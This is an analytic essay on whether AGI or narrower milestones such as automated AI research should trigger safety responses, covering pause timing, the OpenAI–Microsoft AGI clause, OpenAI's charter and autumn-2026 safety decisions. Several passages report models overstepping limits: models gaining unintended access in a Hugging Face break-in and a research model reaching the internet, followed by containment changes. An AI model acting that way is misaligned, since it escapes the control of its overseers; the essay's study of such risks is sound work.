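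Alexander thought that the right time for a pause had probably arrived, but that people should start organising one before they need it. AI will always be a better research assistant next year, so there will always be that reason to wait, and a coordinated slowdown takes too long to arrange once it is needed. That same month, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support work on the tools that a slowdown would need, such as ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement. The letter didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

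Christiano argued that a pause also depends on security, and he thought laboratories' security was too weak for a delay to achieve much. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back, someone might well steal the system or the techniques behind it, and rivals would then carry on. He also doubted that companies had mature enough risk assessment and governance to notice when things were going wrong. So although a company can stop deploying a model within a day, an effective pause may take a year or more to put in place because the security work has to come first.

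Using AI to solve the problem has a similar weakness. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some challenges will come before there is any aligned superintelligence to help with them. The AI Futures Project considers a plan in which one company builds a lead of one to six months and then uses it for safety research, and expects the work to be rushed and inadequate.

Ord illustrated the case for preparing early with a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect none for ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan that it can use at the first sign of trouble. It should also start on the earthworks, in case there turns out to be time to finish them. The town starts both the planning and the digging before any warning sign, so only the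 evacuation itself depends on a trigger.

Ord applies the same reasoning to careers and institutions. He accepts that AI might arrive before a five-year project is finished, which could reduce the project's expected value by a fifth or even half. He would still recommend it over a quick project if its impact would otherwise be ten or a hundred times greater. Many important responses, including treaties and strong security, therefore do take too long, but only to the extent that nobody has started on them.

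### Where the conclusion flips

The timing condition from the first section shows how much depends on response time. Let G be the gap between AI gaining the dangerous abilities and reaching AGI, and let W be the window between AI gaining those abilities and the point of no return. With D for the detection lag and R for the response time, a plan that waits for AGI is in time if

G + D + R ≤ W

A plan that waits only for the dangerous abilities is in time if

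D + R ≤ W

As an invented example, suppose AI becomes able to automate AI research in January 2028 and reaches AGI in January 2029, people notice each milestone three months after it happens, and the point of no return is July 2030. Then G is 12 months, D is 3 months and W is 30 months.

| Response time | Plan that waits for AGI | Plan that waits for AI research automation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 months to spare | 24 months to spare |
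| 6 months | 9 months to spare | 21 months to spare |
| 12 months | 3 months to spare | 15 months to spare |
| 18 months | 3 months late | 9 months to spare |
| 24 months | 9 months late | 3 months to spare |
| 3 years | 21 months late | 9 months late |

Waiting for AGI leaves enough time for any response that takes up to 15 months, so a team that wants to change its research topic could ignore the argument. Waiting for research automation leaves enough time for responses of up to 27 months. The choice of milestone matters only for responses that take between 15 and 27 months, such as an 18-month security programme. A law that takes three years would come too late with either milestone, so its supporters would have to act on a forecast or start without a trigger.

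The narrower milestone has an advantage of exactly G if people detect both milestones equally quickly, but they might not. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, by Dean Ball, argues that automated research could speed up AI progress dramatically without most of the public and most policymakers noticing. If they took 12 months to learn that AI had automated research and still only three to recognise AGI, the narrower milestone would lose most of its advantage, allowing responses that take up to 18 months, compared with 15 for AGI.

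Nobody knows the date of the point of no return, so whether a response comes in time is a matter of probability. Suppose the date is equally likely to fall at any time from January 2029 to January 2033. With the original three-month lags, a two-year response has a 69% chance of being in time if it starts from research automation and a 44% chance if it starts from AGI. For a one-year response, the chances are 94% and 69%. Each month of delay lowers the chance by about two percentage points, so there is no response time at which the plan suddenly stops working.

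### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against any AGI milestone

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who helped run the experiment with unpublished papers, also think that nobody should wait for AGI, but their reason is different. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AGI's arrival will not be an event at all, rather than that it will come too late. The essay builds on their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which they compare AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that changed the world but stayed under human direction.

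Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a good milestone for the Manhattan Project because its explosion left no doubt that the scientists had succeeded. It also had an immediate impact, helping to end the Second World War and changing the balance of power between countries. Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI will be neither as obvious nor as sudden, though many people expect it to be both.

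Narayanan and Kapoor were writing shortly after OpenAI released o3, a model that could search the web and use other tools as it reasoned. The economist Tyler Cowen called it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor asked readers to imagine a far more competent system of the same design. It could play superhuman chess by downloading and running a chess program, and it would meet some definitions of AGI. But it would still be unable to learn a new skill from experience without retraining, and it would probably fail badly at many real tasks. They reasoned that if AGI were as momentous as a nuclear explosion, experts would not disagree about whether it had arrived.

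They think better definitions wouldn't solve this. Whether a machine outperforms people at most valuable work depends partly on what people allow it to do. An AI can't replace a medical researcher if nobody will let it run experiments on patients, however capable it is. Like Aguilera Briones, they think only AI's spread through the economy would settle the question, and expect that to take decades. A definition based on how the machine thinks is hard to test because we can't easily observe understanding. Exam scores would make testing easy, but they encourage companies to build systems that pass exams without being much use.

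Narayanan and Kapoor think technology changes the world mainly through adoption, so they deny that AGI would have an immediate impact. Somebody has to turn a model into products, train workers to use them, reorganise firms and change the law. These steps took decades for electricity and computers, and they expect the same of AI. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it continued for decades. They also expect people to move to other tasks as AI takes over some of their current ones, which would make a sudden collapse in employment unlikely.

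They apply similar reasoning to catastrophe. They define capability as what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power as its ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system by choosing what it can reach and who supervises it. Companies have business reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and regulators can give them more. They therefore think people can stay in control of AI at any level of capability.

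This undermines AGI as a trigger in a different way from the four-part argument. That argument assumes that AI reaches AGI on a definite date, but only after its capabilities have already created a danger. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the timing condition has no definite date for M, and P depends on how people deploy AI rather than on what it can do.

Narrower triggers have this problem too. A laboratory test might show that AI can run a cyberattack or design an experiment, but not who will use that ability or what defences they will meet. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, argued that a company's announcement that its AI had built its own successor would also be ambiguous. It could mean that the AI had tried thousands of small adjustments and kept the ones that helped, which older software could already do,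 or that it had replaced the creativity of every AI researcher in the world. A government that had made such an announcement a trigger would not know whether to act.

In the same talk, Narayanan separated self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argued that none implies another. He agreed with people who say AGI is already here, in the sense that existing models could transform the economy once firms had spent a couple of decades adapting to them. No further capability milestone would bring about those benefits. He noted that agents' accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, but their reliability, by his team's measure, had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

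Slow adoption is a strong argument about jobs and growth, but a weaker one where a single organisation can use AI without waiting for anybody else. Criminals can use AI to break into a network without first retraining a workforce or changing the law. An AI company that automates its own research has to reorganise only itself, and Cotra expects obstacles such as regulation and company culture to delay adoption within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years. The break-in at Hugging Face also complicates the distinction between capability and power, because the models used their capability to gain access that nobody had meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that OpenAI had contained its models badly and could learn to do it better. But a system that is good at finding ways out is harder to contain, so how much power people can withhold from an AI depends partly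 on its capability.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for self-improvement. In 2025 they doubted that AI research would accelerate without limit, but acknowledged that they could be wrong and called for early-warning systems to detect such acceleration. They added that no definition of AGI would work as a warning, since AGI could arrive long before or long after rapid self-improvement. They took a similar position in November 2026, when *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will regularly test whether agents can do open-ended AI research, partly to give early warning. They therefore think at least one narrow capability is worth watching, though they don't think reaching it would determine what happens next.

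For most other risks, they want society to become resilient enough to withstand misuse and accidents whichever models are available. They expect highly capable models to remain easy to obtain, which limits what anyone can achieve by restricting access or aligning a few companies' models. Hospitals and utilities can start repairing their software now, without first agreeing on which milestone AI has reached.

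## What happened when AGI itself was used as a trigger

Narayanan and Kapoor complained that experts would never agree on when AGI had arrived. This was a practical problem for Microsoft and OpenAI, because their contract depended on whether it had. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stop competing if a suitable rival came close to AGI. Neither commitment took effect, although by September 2026 OpenAI's president believed the company had reached AGI.

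### The Microsoft clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its preferred partner for selling what OpenAI called its pre-AGI technologies. If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. The software developer Willison (2026) traced the wording through several versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over money. Under a 2023 agreement, which the news site The Information reported the following year, OpenAI would instead reach AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profit that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

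The test was what the systems could earn, so somebody would still have had to estimate the profit, even though a profit figure sounds firmer than a list of abilities. The test also had little to do with danger, since a popular shopping assistant might earn $100 billion and a model that could break into power stations might never do so.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and announced new terms with Microsoft (OpenAI, 2025). Under these terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The companies needed independent verification because OpenAI would keep more of its revenue after AGI and Microsoft would lose some of its rights. The companies did not specify in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what standard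 it would apply.

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly confirmed that the definition of AGI in their own agreement, and the process for judging it, were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April they amended the agreement so that AGI no longer affected its terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026).

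| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not covered in the announcement |
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
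| Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for developers | Until AGI | Ended |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the companies changed their contract because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft was concerned that this would be a breach. This reported cause was unrelated to progress in AI. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reportedly negotiated the changes over a few weeks. OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through any cloud company and a limit on what it owed. Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not end early, and it stopped giving OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models. In August 2025, two months before Altman agreed to a deal that depended on AGI, he had called it "not a super useful term", according to another Decoder article.

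This trigger was commercial. A finding of AGI would have changed who could use OpenAI's research and how long OpenAI had to share its revenue, but it would not have obliged anyone to pause training, tighten security or run more tests. The only published term that mentioned safety gave Microsoft rights to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not describe.

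The original AGI clause had a better claim to a public purpose than the later version, which had a panel of experts to apply it but was mostly about money. OpenAI had originally reserved the governance of AGI for its nonprofit, and because Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI, the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the company's first restructuring plan, pointed out that this was no longer possible. The nonprofit kept its power over safety decisions and the appointment of directors but lost any special right to govern AGI.

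### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

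A forecast is enough to set off this safety trigger, so it could take effect up to two years earlier than a promise to act once AGI exists. But OpenAI did not specify whose forecast would count, and the choice matters. In July 2026, the median forecast date for the weaker Metaculus question was well under two years away, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put AGI decades away.

Both forecasts also cover AGI from any developer, whereas the promise concerns one particular rival. Suppose there is an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and that OpenAI and three rivals are equally likely to be first. Each rival has a 20% chance of being first. If "success" means building AGI first, the condition isn't met, even though AGI is probably close and the developers are evenly matched. If it means building AGI at all, several rivals might qualify at once and OpenAI would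 have to choose which one to help. It would also have to judge whether any of them was safety-conscious enough, and a company has good reason to doubt that about its competitors.

The promise formally remains in force. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, made the charter a condition of letting OpenAI restructure. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a similar commitment. Not For Private Gain welcomed this but thought the promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it had not done.

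OpenAI's leaders have since said less about the promise to stop competing with a rival. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the Microsoft amendment, set out five principles and left out the promise. Altman expected that OpenAI would at times have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, but this is a much smaller concession than ceasing to compete with a rival. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes a little too far, because Altman did not withdraw the charter and OpenAI still had it on its website in August.

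In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still accepted the commitment and to describe how it had prepared for it. Even these critics did not argue that the condition had been met. The Metaculus forecast would partly support that argument, but anyone making it would still have to name the rival. The commitment never applies if OpenAI builds AGI first.

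### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached to it. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" instead, according to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

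Brockman had been vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought the model that crossed most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. In OpenAI's early days, he and his colleagues had expected a moment that everybody would recognise as AGI, but he admitted that it "hasn't played out like that at all". A claim that the AGI era has begun is also harder to disprove than a claim that AGI has been achieved. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, compared it to dating the smartphone era from the first smartphone, which couldn't do most of what phones do now, and judged Astra to be "proto-AGI".

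Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang sells the chips that OpenAI used to train the model. TechSpot (2026) pointed out that this was his second such announcement of the year, and that he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that investors took little notice.

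The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* then criticised Huang for never defining AGI, and Marcus for abandoning the well-educated-adult definition he had helped to write in favour of a harder list of ten tasks. Some of those tasks looked more like superintelligence. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up the list earlier and regarded success on eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality.

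The AGI Society compared Astra's results with this list and with many older proposals, including Turing's imitation game and a test of whether a machine can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of them, so for those the society had only evidence from earlier GPT models, or none. The available results were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work.

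Astra's most telling results came from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software for every company's models, and 99.9% with software that kept OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Which score someone cites may depend on whether they think a mind should come with its own memory or want every model tested in the same way. The organisers warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

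Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's remarks would have mattered to Microsoft's lawyers, because a formal declaration would have gone to the panel and could have affected OpenAI's payments. He might have chosen his words more carefully. By September the claim had no contractual consequences, so it was weaker evidence of what he or the company believed.

### The safety decisions of autumn 2026

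No AI company or government appears to have changed a safety commitment because of these claims. OpenAI made several important safety decisions around the same time, but for other reasons.

Some changes came before the launch. In August OpenAI slowed its training after the Hugging Face break-in and a preliminary finding that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in the company's safety framework. It delayed Astra's release to add tests, then limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of trusted testers. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had restarted its largest training run by 28 August, a week before Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era.

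The biggest decision came afterwards, when OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the changes that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The pause and the changes were responses to what a model had done, so OpenAI would have had the same reason to pause if nobody had ever used the term AGI.

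Other changes had their own explanations. Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board on 9 September, three days after Huang's post, but the agreement with California set a late-October deadline for having a second director who sat only on that board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement, suggests the appointment may have been a public relations move during an uproar over safety. In November OpenAI brought in four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

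Governments had no AGI trigger either, so an official who believed Brockman's claim would have gained no new duty or power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), Astra's pre-release review in the US was voluntary, and the European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

The closest things to a safety response were statements. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Brockman had told Stratechery that in the new era safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck" to development. Believing that AGI was near may have made both men more cautious, but neither tied a specific action to that belief.

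### Vague tests and willing parties

People can claim or deny AGI as it suits them when nobody has defined the test. Huang could announce it twice in a year for different reasons, and Marcus could reject it by choosing a harder standard than one he had helped to write. A company could also deny having reached AGI if admitting it meant having to stop. An expert panel is a sensible remedy, but only if the experts have a standard to apply, because without one they will repeat the public disagreement in private.

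A clear test for AGI would not have kept the Microsoft clause in place, because the two companies that could invoke it could also cancel it without anyone else's permission, and both preferred a predictable contract. A safety trigger between two AI companies would have the same weakness, and they would be more tempted to renegotiate as the milestone approached and honouring the agreement began to require real sacrifices.

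The charter promise has lasted longer because OpenAI cannot end its agreement with California without the attorney general's written consent, and a court in San Francisco would hear any dispute. These terms protect the promise's wording, but that wording is so loose that OpenAI could keep the charter on its website for years without having to act on it.

Narrower triggers can be renegotiated too. OpenAI's safety framework had no safeguards for models at the critical level, so the company had promised to update it before any model reached that level. Astra reached the critical level before the update, and Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising. In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a second, weaker framework, without the earlier commitment to stop development at the critical level, to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalise the company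 for breaching the weaker framework. Even so, the cyber threshold was specific enough for OpenAI's staff to decide that Astra had met it, and they held back a finished product because of it.

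## Automated AI research as an earlier milestone

Automated AI research could bring many dangers closer at once, not just the one covered by OpenAI's cyber threshold, which is why many people in AI safety think it matters more than any other milestone. Suppose that some weapon-design ability is six years away at today's pace of research, and that a defence against it takes three years to build. The defence would then be ready three years early. If automation triples the pace of research but the defence still takes three years, the ability arrives in two years, a year before the defence is ready.

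In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo ranked five problems with building superintelligence: losing control of it, concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons. To him, delaying superintelligence means not letting AI automate its own development as fast as it can. He would worry even if a company kept control of the process, because its chief executive might use an army of obedient superintelligences to take over the country, and China and Russia might anticipate this. He thought that automation had begun, since AI already wrote huge amounts of code at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that neither company had automated the whole process.

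Faster AI research could also help defenders. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give the example of AI that predicts how and when terrorists might attack. People would be safer if research produced this before AI that helps terrorists make weapons. But Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research is harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure than capability.

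### The feedback loop

AI research feeds back on itself in four steps:

1. People and AI systems run experiments and find better software for AI, such as more efficient training methods.
2. With better software, a developer gets a more capable model from the same chips.
3. The more capable model does more of the research, or does it better.
4. The extra research effort leads to the next improvement, which is usually harder to find than the last.

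Whether automated AI research speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research it can do. The first doubling takes 12 months. The second begins with twice the research effort but needs more work, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. It takes 9 months if it needs one and a half times as much work, and 18 months if it needs three times as much.

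| Doubling of software efficiency | Each needs 1.5 times the work of the last | Each needs twice the work | Each needs three times the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Third | 7 months | 12 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 5 months | 12 months | 41 months |

Progress speeds up if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, and slows down if it yields less. The yield is about 1.7 doublings if each doubling of efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and about 0.6 if it takes three times as much.

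If the 1.5-times pattern continued, software efficiency would become infinite after 48 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of growth. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so the pattern would have to break at some point. In the three-times column, AI does all the research from the start and progress still slows down, which is a counterexample to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion.

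Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. In their model, it sustains an acceleration by itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

The return to research is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. They put it at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate the last term at 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

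The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the speed-up, but that the gain per point is rising.

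This result depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. With the other figures unchanged, that estimate raises the return to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would already be enough. The calculation is too rough to show whether AI companies have crossed the threshold.

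The speed of progress is also not enough to tell whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a similar model to show that the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can be fast without self-amplification, for instance because a company's researchers were already very productive.

The loop also needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely at first in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. AI might then improve quickly in those fields but slowly at teaching or management, which would widen the gap between research automation and AGI. But research automation would also matter less than its reputation suggests, because it would not speed up progress in every other ability.

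### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

"Automated AI research" could mean anything from a coding assistant to a laboratory with no staff. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three degrees of automation by what would happen to output if all the people stopped working.

If people were removed from farming, output would fall by 100%, because tractors don't plough fields by themselves. AI reaches what Cotra calls adequacy once removing the people would no longer stop the work entirely, because AI alone could make some progress, however slow and clumsy. It reaches parity when removing it would slow the work more than removing the people would, and supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess programs have reached supremacy, since a person can do no better than defer to a strong one on every move.

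The two losses need not add up to 100%. Without farm machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without farmers they would still fall by 100%. Similarly, AI could become indispensable to an AI company long before it could do the company's work without humans.

Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary. This definition places full automation somewhat beyond parity but short of supremacy. She warns that when a milestone may be only a few years away, changing its definition can double or triple the forecast time until it arrives.

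Cotra doubts that automated AI research has reached adequacy. She thinks a company staffed only by AI agents would get stuck within weeks. But she would not be shocked to be wrong, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. AI could reach adequacy unnoticed, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could only just do it.

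Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years later, and supremacy within another year. In this example, adequacy comes in month 0, parity in month 24 and supremacy in month 36, a laboratory needs two years to harden its security, and people notice each milestone immediately. She doesn't date the point of no return, so the table shows two possible dates.

| Response starts at | Response takes effect | If the point of no return is parity | If the point of no return is supremacy |
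|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (month 0) | Month 24 | Just in time | 12 months to spare |
| Parity (month 24) | Month 48 | 24 months late | 12 months late |
| Supremacy (month 36) | Month 60 | 36 months late | 24 months late |

Full automation by the 25% definition comes after parity, so it is also too late. Only adequacy is early enough, and it is the hardest to notice. If people take more than a year to notice it, a response that takes two years will finish too late even if the point of no return is supremacy. A six-month response could start at parity and still finish half a year before supremacy.

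Anyone planning a two-year response would have to begin it based on a forecast of adequacy, or arrange a test for adequacy. A company could give an isolated group of agents a budget and leave them alone for a few months to see whether they improved anything. Narayanan and Kapoor's six-day experiment with unpublished papers was a small version of this test.

### Automation and acceleration

Some thresholds for AI research are based on automation, meaning how much of the work AI can do without people, and others on acceleration, meaning how much faster AI improves. Either can happen without the other. A fully automated laboratory might progress no faster than before if it is short of chips, and excellent tools might greatly speed up a laboratory still staffed by people.

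The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework has levels for both accelerating AI research and fully automating it. Chan and colleagues report that a model reaches the "high" level if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". This is a mild form of acceleration because the model boosts human researchers. A model reaches the "critical" level if it can do all of AI research by itself, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

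Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one level for models that could significantly accelerate AI development, and recommends strong security for them. It has another for models that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Anthropic's threshold describes acceleration, with two years of progress at the earlier rate happening in one year.

An acceleration threshold tends to take longer to detect than an automation threshold, because someone has to measure progress for long enough to see that it has sped up. Testers can check whether a system can automate research before a company uses it to do so.

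The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks five levels of ability. The wording for the first level comes from the group's 2026 updates.

| Level | Definition | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Parity in coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI can do all AI research, with judgement equal to the best human researcher's | Full automation |
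| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median | Superhuman research |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | General ability |
| Artificial superintelligence | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | General ability |

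None of these is an acceleration threshold, though the group's model also estimates speed. The group treats top-expert-dominating AI as AGI, so its scale puts full research automation before AGI. The gap might be short. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three. On those odds, a three-year legislative process that began when the automated coder arrived would probably end after superintelligence had arrived.

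In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August 2026 the project reported slightly earlier dates again, and said that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. A third forecaster in the group gave a 60% chance that the automated coder would arrive by January 2030.

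These dates depend on some guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticised the group's earlier method because one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially. The group now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers.

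In a simplified version of the new method, the speed-up minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that the doubling time is five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The speed-up minus one would then rise from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. With a doubling time of ten months, it would arrive in early 2030.

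### Chips and experiment time

The main argument against expecting a rapid acceleration is that AI research needs chips and time as well as researchers, because developers test ideas by training models. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. If automation gave a company a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

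Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, adding researchers without adding chips achieves nothing, just as hiring more drivers without buying more lorries delivers no more goods. If it is well above one, researchers can largely make up for missing chips. In their baseline model, researchers and chips were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimate fell to about zero.

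Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu had little data, and they and their co-authors in Cunningham et al. call the findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related limit on training. Some software improvements pay off mainly in large models. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale 30 times larger. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this pattern:

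C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles C from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If capability works this way, automated researchers could produce much better algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use.

Amdahl's law applies to training too. Once AI has made one step almost free, further gains have to come from the others.

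People can be a bottleneck for the same reason, but better AI may shrink the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect separately from the other effect of better software, which is that each chip can do more AI work. The model leaves out limits on chips for experiments, so it cannot show whether those limits would stop an acceleration.

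In the AI Futures Project's model, better coding helps less and less as a project runs short of computing power for experiments. The August update also accounts for the time needed to train a new AI model before a software improvement can help with research. This delay makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

The group's main reply is that AI could gain better research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. An AI with better taste makes more progress with the same chips. In the group's fastest scenarios, better taste alone makes each doubling of capability quicker than the last. The August update mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched the research taste of human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland adds that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips.

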